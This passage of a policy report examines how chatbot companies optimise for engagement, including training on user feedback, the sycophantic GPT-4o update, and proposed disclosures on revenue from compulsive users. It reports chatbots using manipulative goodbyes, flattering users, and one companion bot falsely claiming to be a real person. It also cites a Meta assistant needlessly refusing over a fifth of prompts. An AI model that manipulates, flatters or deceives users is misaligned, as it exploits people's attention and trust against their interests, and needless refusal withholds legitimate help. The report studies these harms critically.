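| Hints at "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

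All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer. The hint worked best, and it didn't make people significantly more likely to say they would quit. People who received it stayed out of curiosity, not because they expected to enjoy the conversation more. A third experiment found that the hint worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship.

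The effect is easy to overstate. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, refers to the number of messages, which started close to zero. Measured in time, the hint added 82 seconds. In a sample of participants who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three quarters said again that they wanted to leave, so some of the extra messages were repeated goodbyes. The participants were also paid volunteers who said goodbye because they were instructed to, not because they had their own reason to leave.

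At six ads an hour and $10 per thousand ads, 82 seconds would earn an app about a seventh of a cent. The tactic would therefore matter to revenue mainly if it also made people come back or keep subscribing, which the experiments didn't test.

### How training can increase use

A company can also raise use without adding any feature, by changing which replies the chatbot tends to give. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains ChatGPT after the model has learned to predict text:

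1. The model learns from examples of good answers, written by people or by other models.
2. It writes new answers to a set of prompts.
3. Reward signals score each answer, for example for accuracy, safety and whether users like it.
4. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

The scores often come from a second model, called a reward model, trained to predict people's reactions. If it predicts whether people will keep talking, training favors replies that keep them talking.

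Developers of social chatbots were trying to keep people using them long before ChatGPT became popular. Microsoft released XiaoIce in China in 2014 and measured engagement by the number of turns in a conversation, which averaged 23 according to *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018). Chai went further and used people's behavior to choose the replies. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes reward models that learned from signs such as whether a user sent another message. The app generated several possible replies and showed the user the one with the highest score.

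Conversations became up to 70 percent longer, and user retention, which Chai measured over 30 days in groups of at least 10,000 new users, rose by more than 30 percent. The model was very small by today's standards and had a lot of room for improvement, so the same method might achieve less now. Chai's low rate of manipulative goodbyes in the later audit suggests that a company can train for longer conversations without making its characters beg people to stay.

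Meta has published the most detailed recent account of training for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters that people can talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to increase breadth, which is how regularly people used the characters during a week, and depth, which is how much they used them if they used them at all.

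Meta paid reviewers to choose the more engaging of two replies and trained a reward model on their choices. It also trained models to predict whether a user would reply within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and used these predictions to select training examples. It then tested each new version against the previous one on random groups of users for seven days. Between July 2024 and April 2025, seven of eight new versions increased engagement. The largest gains from a single version were 8.8 percent in engagement breadth and 19.4 percent in engagement depth.

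This is strong evidence that a large company deliberately trained a chatbot for engagement and succeeded. But some of the gain probably came from improvements that users would welcome. During the project, the chatbot got better at following instructions, and the share of real users' prompts that it needlessly refused fell from over 20 percent to under 5 percent. Each test also lasted only a week, and average engagement doesn't show whether the extra use came from casual or compulsive users.

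### How training for approval produces flattery

A company that only wants people to like its chatbot can also end up with one they find hard to leave. Suppose many people ask a chatbot whether to quit their jobs to sell candles. Half the time it explains the risks, and half the time it calls the idea brilliant. Of the people who get the warning, 5 percent give a thumbs-up, compared with 8 percent of those who get praise.

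Training that rewards thumbs-ups will favor praise. Companies usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so that training doesn't ruin its other abilities. With a common form of this penalty, the best-scoring model multiplies the original odds of praise by

e^(d / β)

Here d is the difference in reward between the two answers, and β is the strength of the penalty. In the example, d is 0.08 − 0.05, or 0.03. If β is 0.01, the odds of praise rise by a factor of e³, or about 20, and the chatbot gives praise 95 percent of the time. With a stronger penalty, where β is 0.03, it gives praise 73 percent of the time.

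A slight preference for flattery among users can lead a chatbot to flatter them almost every time. If a person returns each evening because the chatbot praises everything they write, the company gains a regular user, even if nobody there wanted the chatbot to flatter people or make them dependent.

Meta tested training its general assistant, Meta AI, to earn more heart reactions from users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe training a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart. They gave this reward a weight of 0.1 in one version of the assistant and 0.3 in another, alongside fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. In a live test, the first version received 9.7 percent more hearts than one trained without the reward, and the second 28 percent more. The tone became more positive and bubbly. The heavier weight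 also lowered the helpfulness score more than the lighter one did.

Users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active a week later, though this is only a correlation. But what a chatbot learns depends heavily on which reaction the company rewards, and training for hearts didn't simply teach the model to prolong conversations. People often use a heart to end a chat on a friendly note, so when the researchers gave hearts too much weight in training, the model kept writing things like "Bye! Sending Love!"

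### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained that it praised absurd ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28 and later wrote that the update had also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

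Before OpenAI released the update, a few expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. But standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI released it. The company later called that the wrong decision.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, later found that return visits had also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said that users who tried the update, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH did too much to keep conversations going, but OpenAI gave more weight to the metrics.

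OpenAI trained its HH model partly on ratings, then looked at return visits when it chose among several finished versions. The known evidence doesn't show that it trained the model directly to bring people back. Choosing among finished versions is a weaker kind of optimization, because the company can only pick from the versions it has. But it still favors whatever brings people back, and a company that releases several updates a year repeats the choice each time.

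User feedback also shaped GPT-4o more generally. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, as quoted in a blog post, reports that the model learned from users' picks between two answers. ChatGPT showed such comparisons millions of times a day. Withdrawing HH therefore didn't solve the whole problem. OpenAI went back to a version from March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic.

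Fortune reported that OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, already said at the time that the assistant should help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". This supports OpenAI's claim that the flattery was unintended. It also shows that a written rule has little effect if the training rewards something else.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

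When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it cut off access to GPT-4o. Platformer reported a large backlash, and OpenAI brought the old model back. In January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13, and users protested again, partly because they found GPT-5.2 cold. OpenAI said that 0.1 percent of users still used GPT-4o every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people.

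The protests show that some people were strongly attached to one model, but not that their use was compulsive. A writer might miss GPT-4o's style without ever having used it compulsively. OpenAI also risked little money by refusing. If all 100,000 people had been paying $20 a month and canceled, the company would have lost $24 million a year, about 0.2 percent of its 2025 revenue.

### What the companies say and have changed

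OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company builds ChatGPT "to help users thrive and reach their goals". Wong said it also tracks whether people return, because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Returning is often a sign of usefulness, but people also came back more often to HH, which OpenAI decided within days was worse for them.

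After the episode, OpenAI said it would test new models for sycophancy and could block a release over a model's personality, even if users liked it. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o. ChatGPT also began suggesting breaks during long sessions. These reminders are much weaker than the time limits in the social media experiment, because a user can dismiss them and keep typing.

Some later changes to ChatGPT reduced its invitations to keep chatting. TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* reports that OpenAI cut back on "teaser-style" phrasing in GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. The term seems to describe hints of "one more thing", like those that worked so well in the goodbye experiment. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced a default model that avoids unnecessary follow-up questions when people ask for casual advice, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default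 ChatGPT more personal* (2026). The model also draws more on past chats, files and email, which saves users from repeating themselves but may also make ChatGPT harder to leave.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted person who cares about our well-being is. It also tells Claude not to encourage reliance that isn't in a person's real interest. Like the Model Spec, it describes how the company wants its chatbot to behave, and only tests can show how the chatbot does behave.

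Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe two outside tests of GPT-5. In October 2025, Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found that it detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o did but missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT lab that worked with OpenAI on the four-week trial found that GPT-5 responded much better in simulated crises but still had trouble when users said they felt addicted to chatbots. OpenAI has replaced GPT-5 several times since then, so its newer models may do better or worse.

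### Is revenue the reason?

The link between design and revenue is clearest in companion apps. Paradot, for example, uses people's relationships with its characters to sell subscriptions, by offering them to users who want to see a character's memories.

Meta's financial motive is less direct. Its researchers measured engagement rather than revenue, and a conversation with an AI character may earn the company nothing by itself. But when a character brings someone back to Instagram, Meta can also show them ads in their feed.

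OpenAI had less to gain from heavy use when it released HH, because ChatGPT didn't show ads yet. It could still benefit if extra visits led to subscriptions or helped it impress investors.

The company also faced pressure to grow. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. One goal was to increase daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. In December, Altman called for "better use of user signals" in a memo that the Wall Street Journal obtained. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, interprets this as a plan to boost engagement even if that meant more flattery, but the phrase could equally mean learning which answers people find useful.

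By April 2026 OpenAI had missed several monthly sales targets and was still struggling to keep subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). This gives OpenAI a financial reason to make ChatGPT more appealing, and the quickest way to measure appeal is to count returning users.

OpenAI has also made decisions that probably reduced use, at least for a while. It withdrew HH, made GPT-5 less validating and retired GPT-4o despite protests. It may have acted out of concern for users, to protect its reputation, or both. HH had become a public embarrassment within a weekend, so withdrawing it was also good business. If the model's flattery had been just as effective but less obvious, users would have found it harder to notice and OpenAI would have lost more by withdrawing the model.

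## What disclosures would reveal reliance on compulsive use?

The most useful disclosure would be the share of a chatbot company's revenue and profit that comes from people who have trouble controlling their use, alongside their share of all users. No company publishes this. Usage records alone aren't enough to calculate it, because a programmer's log may look the same as that of someone who can't stop. A company would have to survey a sample of its users and match their answers to what they pay. Other figures would be easier to produce but also easier to misread or manipulate.

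### Revenue, profit and retention by level of use

A company could rank its users by hours of use, divide them into ten equal groups, and publish the revenue and profit from each. That would show whether it earns more from heavy users, though not whether those users are vulnerable. If the users are all subscribers paying the same flat fee, each group supplies 10 percent of revenue, so only the profit figures would be informative.

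A company could hide its heaviest users by counting more people as users. Suppose 1 million people use an app every week and another 4 million opened it once during the year. The top tenth of all users would then be 500,000 people, or half of the weekly users, so an average for that group would combine the heaviest users with many moderate ones. The company could also divide the cost of training new models among users in proportion to their hours of use. Its heaviest users would then look unprofitable, even though the company would have spent the same on training without them. An auditor could prevent both problems by reporting paying users separately and counting only the cost of the computing that their use requires.

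Retention by usage decile would show whether heavy users keep paying for longer. But if the company ranks people by their total hours over a year, those who stay for all twelve months will tend to land in the top deciles because they had more time to accumulate hours. Ranking people by their hours in the first month avoids this, but wouldn't show whether the extra hours caused the renewals. To show that, a company could publish how much each randomized test of a new feature changed both hours and renewals. It would have to list every test in advance so that it couldn't publish only the harmless ones.

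A company could disclose all its ad revenue from people who often have emotional conversations, whatever they were discussing when the ads appeared. This would reveal more than ad revenue from the emotional conversations alone, which would show only whether the company profits directly from people in distress. OpenAI could report almost no revenue from those conversations because it bars ads near sensitive topics, yet still show the same people ads at other times. A company could still lower the broader figure by defining "emotional" narrowly.

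### Night use, regret and failed attempts to cut down

Use between midnight and 5 a.m. could show where a chatbot is keeping people from sleeping. The number of people who use it on several nights a week would be more informative than the share of messages sent at night, because a few people could send most of those messages. Some of these users will be nurses on night shifts or people who can't sleep for other reasons. A company could hide the pattern by reporting times in its own time zone instead of the user's. It could also count coding agents that run while their owners sleep, then dismiss a high figure as the result of programming.

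Regret is a better measure than hours of use for distinguishing a programmer who uses a chatbot heavily from a person who can't stop. A company could ask a random sample of users, a day after a session, how much of that time they wish they had spent on something else. This would be simpler than the social media experiment as a way to estimate unwanted use. The company could get a lower figure by asking right after a helpful answer, or by leaving out people who had deleted the app because they regretted using it.

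Failed attempts to cut down are close to the definition of compulsive use, and a company can record some of them. A person may set a time limit and override it, or delete the app and reinstall it two days later. But the number of failures can rise when a company does more to help. Suppose one app hides its time limit in a menu, so only 10 of 1,000 users set one, and 6 of them override it. Another app offers the limit to everyone, and 200 of 1,000 users set one and 60 override it. The second app has ten times as many failures, but 140 of its users kept to their limits, compared with 4 at the first. A company should therefore publish attempts as well as failures. Neither number would include people who tried to stop without telling the app, and someone who switched to a rival chatbot would appear to have succeeded.

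### How to produce the central figure

The procedure would combine the strengths of gambling surveys and account records:

1. An outside auditor draws a random sample from the company's records, including free users and people who recently canceled.
2. The people in the sample answer a screening questionnaire that researchers have checked against clinical interviews.
3. The auditor matches the answers to each person's payments, ad revenue, hours and serving cost. The company never sees individual answers.
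4. The auditor publishes totals for large groups only, with the margin of error.

The questionnaire and the bills should cover the same period. The PGSI normally asks about the past twelve months, but Wardle and colleagues asked about the past three, partly to match the period their study covered. A bigger obstacle is that researchers would first have to test a chatbot questionnaire on enough people with serious problems.

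If 3 percent of users screened positive, 20,000 respondents would include about 600 of them, enough to estimate their share of users to within about a quarter of a percentage point. Their share of revenue would be less certain if a few of them spent thousands of dollars on credits. But the company already knows what each user spends, so the auditor can survey a larger fraction of the big spenders and weight the results, much as Forrest and McHale did with frequent gamblers.

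Low response rates are harder to fix. In the bwin study, only 2 percent of customers answered. If people who can't stop were twice as likely as others to answer, a true rate of 3 percent would look like 5.8 percent. The auditor could weight the answers so that respondents matched all users in hours and spending, but people who answer may still differ from people with the same hours who don't. Comparing the results with an independent survey would help show how large this bias is. Wardle and colleagues made such a comparison and found that 34.7 percent of the online casino players in their paid panel scored 3 or more on the PGSI, compared with 28.5 percent in random household surveys.

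The report would need to include profit over the whole time people subscribe, as well as revenue. For example, suppose 3 percent of subscribers to a flat $20 plan use the chatbot compulsively, for 120 hours a month, and renew at a rate of 95 percent, while the others use it for 20 hours a month and renew at 90 percent. The table shows what the compulsive users would contribute.

| Serving cost per hour | Share of monthly revenue | Share of monthly profit | Share of lifetime profit |
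|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 3% | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| $0.02 | 3% | 2.7% | 5.3% |

At 2 cents an hour, each of these users is worth almost twice as much as another subscriber. But the revenue share is 3 percent in both cases, so it would make them look no more valuable than anyone else.

A company could still manipulate an audited figure, for example by treating very large amounts as errors to lower it. A British study by Orford and colleagues estimated that problem gamblers accounted for 20 to 30 percent of spending on activities such as betting terminals and dog races. Wardle and colleagues relay a warning that this may be too low, because the data capped spending on most activities at £501 in a typical month. Someone who spent £5,000 on one of these capped activities would have been counted as spending £501. An auditor working from bills has no reason to impose such a cap.

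### Why automatic detection is not enough

A company might prefer to use software to identify compulsive users from its logs, which would be cheaper than a survey and wouldn't depend on who answers. But when compulsive use is rare, even a fairly accurate detector will wrongly flag many users.

Suppose 1 percent of a chatbot's 1 million users are compulsive. A detector flags 80 percent of the compulsive users (its sensitivity) and leaves 95 percent of the others unflagged (its specificity).

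| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsive | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Not compulsive | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 57,500 | 942,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 14 percent of the 57,500 flagged people are compulsive users. If the company reported revenue from everyone it flagged, most of that revenue could come from people without a problem. For example, if compulsive users each spent five times as much as other users, they would supply 4.8 percent of revenue, but the flagged group would supply 8.6 percent. The gap would be wider if the detector tended to mistakenly flag programmers on expensive plans.

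A company that wanted a low figure could make the detector stricter. With a sensitivity of 30 percent and a specificity of 99.9 percent, it would flag 3,990 people, so the company could report that 0.4 percent of its users showed signs of compulsive use. The first detector would flag 5.75 percent of the same users. OpenAI's estimate of emotional reliance comes from automatic detection, so it also depends on how strict the detector is.

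Anyone who knows the error rates can correct for them:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, that is (0.0575 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.95 − 1), or 1 percent. But the correction is accurate only if the error rates are. If the specificity were really 94.5 percent, the true share would be 0.3 percent, and if it were 95.5 percent, the true share would be 1.7 percent. Few companies could measure specificity that precisely, since they would need to establish who is actually compulsive in a large sample.

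A screening questionnaire also makes mistakes, and the same arithmetic applies to it, so researchers would need to interview some of the people who screen negative as well as those who screen positive. A detector could still help decide whom to survey or who sees a suggestion to take a break. A mistaken suggestion takes a few seconds of a user's time, but automatically locking every flagged account would shut out 49,500 people who had no problem.

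### Anthropic's estimate of unwanted revenue

Anthropic has shown that an AI company can estimate how much it earns from use it doesn't want. In an amended IPO filing on November 2, 2026, it said that customers it had identified as violating its usage policies or commercial terms generated 5 to 7 percent of revenue in the first nine months of the year (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue*, 2026). With revenue of $33.2 billion, that is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The original filing a week earlier gave the same estimate (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth*, 2026).

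Anthropic gave investors the estimate because stricter enforcement could slow its growth, but it did not predict how much revenue it would lose. The estimate counts revenue from customers who broke the rules, some of whom may also have used Claude in permitted ways. An estimate of revenue from compulsive users would have the same limitation, because a person who can't stop talking to a chatbot at night may also use it for work during the day.

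The estimate reveals more about a company's incentives than the number of accounts it bans. Anthropic (2026) reported on its transparency page that it banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. If most of those were free accounts, banning them cost the company almost nothing.

Revenue from compulsive use would be harder to estimate. Anthropic already looks for customers who break its rules, but compulsive use breaks no rule, so the company has no comparable list to match with its bills. Still, Anthropic published a range in the filing, which weakens the argument that a company would need an exact figure for compulsive use before it could publish one.

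### What regulators collect

Gambling regulators have come closest to asking for the central figure. Wardle and colleagues report that the British Gambling Commission asked operators for it in their mandatory Annual Assurance Statements. Because the answers are confidential, outsiders can't check how companies defined a gambling problem or whether their estimates agree with the surveys. The Commission does publish some less sensitive data from large online operators, such as the number of slot machine sessions that last more than an hour. A chatbot regulator could easily publish a similar figure, but long chatbot sessions are weaker evidence of harm because the user may be doing lengthy work, such as writing a dissertation.

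The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has asked chatbot companies the most detailed questions so far. In September 2025 its commissioners voted 3–0 to send orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* covers any chatbot that can simulate human-like communication, for example to give emotional support or advice. It required each company to provide:

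- monthly revenue and profit for each product, with revenue also divided by source and by users' age
- plans to make people's chat sessions longer or more frequent
- the median, 75th percentile and 95th percentile of the minutes people spend per day and per month
- research on harmful effects, including those of "extended or excessive use"
- the times of day when minors use the product, if the company tracks them

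The order doesn't require data on revenue by level of use. The percentiles also show little about how much time the heaviest users spend. If the 95th percentile is three hours a day, 5 percent of users spend at least that long, but they could average four hours or ten.

The FTC required companies to describe any connection they had drawn between the money they make and how much people use the product. A company would therefore have to hand over its revenue by decile only if it had already calculated it, which gives companies a reason not to do the calculation. Meta's alleged decision to end its Mercury research would fit this pattern. Requiring every company to measure the same things would remove that incentive.

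Older people will be hard to distinguish from younger adults in the results of the FTC's order, because it puts everyone aged 25 or older in one group. Yet Senators Scott and Gillibrand (2026), in *Scott Gillibrand Letter to FTC re AI Chatbots*, urged the FTC to examine how AI companions affect at-risk older people. They described a man named Wongbandue, who had trouble focusing after a stroke. A companion chatbot repeatedly assured him that it was a real person and gave him a fake address where they could meet.

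The study had not produced a public report by early December 2026. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) had warned that such studies often take years. In June 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the findings could give lawmakers evidence beyond anecdotes and would also inform the agency's enforcement (Miller and Swift, 2026, *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*). Even a published report may not show how much each company earns, because the FTC reports confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymously.

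In October 2026 the FTC also sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that the subpoenas request information about safety incidents, marketing and privacy policies. They are part of a separate investigation and don't appear to concern compulsive use.

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets outside researchers request internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers approved by a national regulator can request the data to study systemic risks, which include serious harm to people's mental well-being. The company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets.

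Such a request might produce hours of use by decile, but researchers would still need to question consenting users to identify compulsive use. The law also fits chatbots awkwardly because it was written for services that spread users' posts or search the web. A companion app with a few million users would be too small for these rules, even if its users were the most vulnerable.

### Objections

Matching survey answers with bills would create a list of paying customers who admit they can't stop, which an unscrupulous sales team could exploit. The FTC gave a similar concern as a reason for its study, that companies might sell or exploit sensitive information people share with AI companions. This is a good reason to have an auditor do the matching and delete the names afterward. Measuring ad revenue from emotional conversations is harder to reconcile with privacy, because software has to classify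 users' messages, including those from people who never agreed to take part in a study.

Companies can also object that the figures would help their competitors. Profit by decile would reveal a lot about serving costs and prices. The share of revenue from compulsive users would reveal much less, particularly if every company published it at the same time, after a delay of a few months. Companies that sell shares to the public already disclose comparable facts. Anthropic's filing, for example, gave the share of revenue from customers who spent at least $100,000.

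Disagreement about where compulsive use begins is a reason to publish results for several cutoffs rather than withhold them. In the French gambling survey, raising the PGSI cutoff from 3 to 8 reduced problem gamblers' share of spending by more than half, so a reader who saw only one figure might draw the wrong conclusion. The auditor should set the cutoffs before seeing the results so that the company can't choose whichever looks best.

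The hardest objection to answer is that publishing the figures may not change anything. Britain's statements are confidential, so they can't show how the public would respond. Meta published an estimate of problematic use in 2019, and in 2026 it was still in court over how it had designed its apps. That is only one case, and the estimate included no financial figures. But people who already know they can't stop are unlikely to quit because of a percentage in an annual report, and investors may even welcome news that the heaviest users almost never cancel.

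Disclosure has some support among opponents of stricter rules. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) criticizes bans and age verification but lists transparency among the best approaches. Regulators and courts would probably use the disclosed figures more than customers would. If the figures showed that a companion app earned 40 percent of its profit from the 5 percent of users who couldn't stop, a regulator would have grounds to examine the app's notifications and credit sales. If those users accounted for only about 5 percent of profit, the regulator could look elsewhere.

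## Have limits on heavy customers worked elsewhere?

Some limits on heavy customers have worked, mostly where people couldn't easily get around them. Gambling and gambling problems fell after Norway removed its slot machines. But most top games still sold loot boxes after Belgium banned them, and China's 2019 playtime limits for minors did not measurably reduce heavy play. There is little evidence so far that Britain's newest gambling rules work, and Meta's time limits for American teenagers aren't due until early 2027.

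### British rules for gambling operators

Since October 2020, British operators have had to check that a customer can afford their gambling and shows no signs of harm before putting them in a VIP scheme. The Gambling Commission said at the time that the number of VIPs had already fallen by 70 percent under pressure from the regulator. So operators can shrink these schemes quickly, but the former VIPs may have kept losing just as much without an account manager. Repeating Forrest and McHale's study, whose records end in June 2019, would show whether revenue is still as concentrated.

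Operators must also check for signs of financial trouble once a customer's deposits exceed withdrawals by more than £150 in 30 days. The threshold was £500 for the rule's first six months, until February 2025. The check relies on public records such as bankruptcies and court judgments for debt, so it misses someone who is gambling away their wages but has no such record yet. If the check finds a warning sign, the operator must consider what to do but doesn't have to stop the customer from gambling.

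The government limited stakes on online slot machines to £5 a spin in April 2025, and to £2 for people aged 18 to 24 the next month. These limits slow losses but don't cap them. Each spin must last at least 2.5 seconds, which allows up to 1,440 spins an hour. On a machine that pays back 95 percent, a person who bets £5 a spin at that pace can expect to lose £360 an hour, or £144 if they bet £2. According to the Commission's data, online slot revenue in the first months after the change was higher than a year earlier, although it might have grown faster without the limits.

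The statutory levy, which also began in April 2025, takes 1.1 percent of online operators' revenue to pay for research, prevention and treatment. An operator that wins £10,300 from a customer pays £113 in levy, so the levy hardly changes how much a heavy loser is worth. Any benefit would have to come from the research, prevention and treatment it funds. No published evaluation appears to have isolated the effect on gambling harm of the levy, the stake limits or the financial checks.

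### Norway's loss limits

Norway removed all slot machines from shops and other public places in July 2007. *Gambling Behaviour and the Prevalence of Gambling Problems in Adult EGM Gamblers when EGMs are Banned* (Lund, 2009) compared surveys from before and after the ban. Afterwards, people gambled less and had fewer gambling problems, with little sign that they had switched to other games. From 2009 the state monopoly, Norsk Tipping, brought in replacement machines that work only with a personal card and stop when the player reaches a loss limit.

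The effect of Norsk Tipping's overall loss limit is harder to judge. The limit is 20,000 kroner a month, which allows a person to lose about €20,000 a year. The top 1 percent of British online accounts lost an average of £10,300, a little over half that, so the Norwegian limit mainly prevents extreme losses and very bad months. University of Bergen surveys estimated that 1.4 percent of Norwegians had a gambling problem in 2019 and 0.6 percent in 2022. In those years, Norway also restricted advertising by foreign gambling sites and payments to them, and the pandemic disrupted gambling, so the loss limit may explain only part of the fall or none.

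A monopoly can enforce a limit on nearly all of a customer's legal gambling. Sweden, which has many licensed operators, capped online casino deposits during the pandemic at 5,000 kronor a week per operator, so someone with accounts at four casinos could deposit 20,000 a week.

Limits that customers choose themselves have worked less well in gambling than in the social media experiment. In *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019) randomly prompted some of 4,328 Finnish customers of a gambling site to set a deposit limit. Prompted customers were more likely to set one, but they lost about as much as customers who got no prompt. Gamblers can choose a limit they will never reach, whereas participants in the social media experiment had help choosing theirs.

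### Self-exclusion

Self-exclusion is stricter because it bars a person altogether. Since March 2020, all licensed online gambling operators in Britain have had to join GAMSTOP, a national scheme that blocks a person from all of them with one request. Sweden has a similar register. *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion* (Håkansson and Widinghoff, 2020), a survey of Swedish online gamblers, found that 38 percent of those who had excluded themselves had gambled anyway. The rest reported no gambling while excluded, but people who sign up have already decided to stop, and some would have managed it without the register.

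The bigger weakness is that most people who lose heavily never sign up for the tool, as the British Columbia casino's records showed. So a company can offer it without giving up much revenue.

### Do limits drive gamblers to unlicensed sites?

Gambling companies argue that hard limits send their biggest customers to unlicensed sites, which have no limits and may ignore self-exclusion. This is plausible because only the heaviest spenders reach a high limit, so they have the most reason to leave.

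The most cited British evidence is a 2021 report by the accounting firm PwC for the industry's trade body. PwC estimated that the share of online gamblers who used an unlicensed site rose from 2.2 percent in 2018–19 to 4.5 percent in 2020, when betting shops were closed for part of the year and there was little sport to bet on. The Gambling Commission responded that the industry was exaggerating the threat. The figures also predate the stake limits and the £150 checks, so they can't show what those rules did.

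A limit can reduce people's losses even if some of them switch to unlicensed casinos. Suppose a limit stops someone from losing £500 a month at a licensed casino, and they then lose £200 a month at an unlicensed one. They are still £300 a month better off, although the unlicensed casino may refuse to pay out winnings. To measure the net effect, researchers would need to track the same people's total losses, for example through bank records. Counting visits to unlicensed sites doesn't show how much people would have lost at licensed sites without the limit.

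### Loot boxes and playtime limits

Belgium's gambling regulator declared in 2018 that paid loot boxes were illegal gambling. Some companies complied, including EA, which stopped selling the currency that players used to buy card packs in its FIFA games. But *Breaking Ban* (Xiao, 2023) found that 82 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium still sold loot boxes. It also showed that players could get around some of the measures companies had taken to comply.

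The study measured whether companies obeyed the ban but didn't measure how much Belgians spent. Since the companies behind most top games ignore the ban, it can't have removed most of the loot boxes on sale. It may also favor companies that break it, since they keep the revenue that law-abiding competitors give up.

From November 2019, China required game companies to limit minors to 90 minutes of play on most days and three hours on public holidays, and to lock them out from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m. Zendle, Flick and colleagues analyzed more than 7 billion hours of play from 2.4 billion accounts in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (2023). They counted play as heavy if it exceeded four hours a day on six days of the week. After the rules took effect, heavy play on an account was 1.14 times as likely in a given week. The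 researchers had decided in advance that an increase of this size would be too small to matter.

The records didn't show players' ages, so including adults could have masked a real effect on children. If minors held a tenth of the heavy accounts and half of them cut back, heavy play would fall by only 5 percent. The data also came from games built with one company's software, and some of those games may not have enforced the rules.

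In 2021 China tightened the limit to one hour a day on Fridays, weekends and holidays. Tencent, the country's largest game company, reported that minors accounted for 0.7 percent of playing time in its Chinese games that September, down from 6.4 percent a year earlier. But Tencent can only count the minors it recognizes, so its figures treat a child who plays on a grandparent's account as an adult.

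### Meta's settlement with the states

The August 2026 settlement between Meta and American states limits time rather than spending, as China did. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* reports that the main agreement, with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, is worth up to $17.1 billion. A separate deal with Texas for more than $1 billion brings the total to about $18 billion.

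About $12.2 billion of the main agreement is guaranteed and payable over ten years, according to PPC Land's (2026) reading of the documents. That is about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The payments are the same however long teenagers scroll, so only the restrictions on use can change how much Meta earns from an extra hour of use.

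Meta will limit under-18s to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined and lock them out of both apps from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can loosen the daily limit. Meta also has to interrupt teens with a notice after 15 minutes of continuous use and with longer pauses after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day.

Messaging doesn't count toward the two hours, and neither do videos of at least 22 minutes. PPC Land points out that this gives Meta a reason to steer teenagers toward long videos. Meta isn't allowed to suggest a long video when a teen reaches the limit, but it can still make long videos more prominent before then.

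An independent auditor, who can examine internal data and documents, will check whether Meta complies. Meta has to provide figures on how well the pauses work for teens who average at least 60 minutes a day and for those who average at least 90. An average for all teenagers could make the pauses look effective even if they worked only on casual users.

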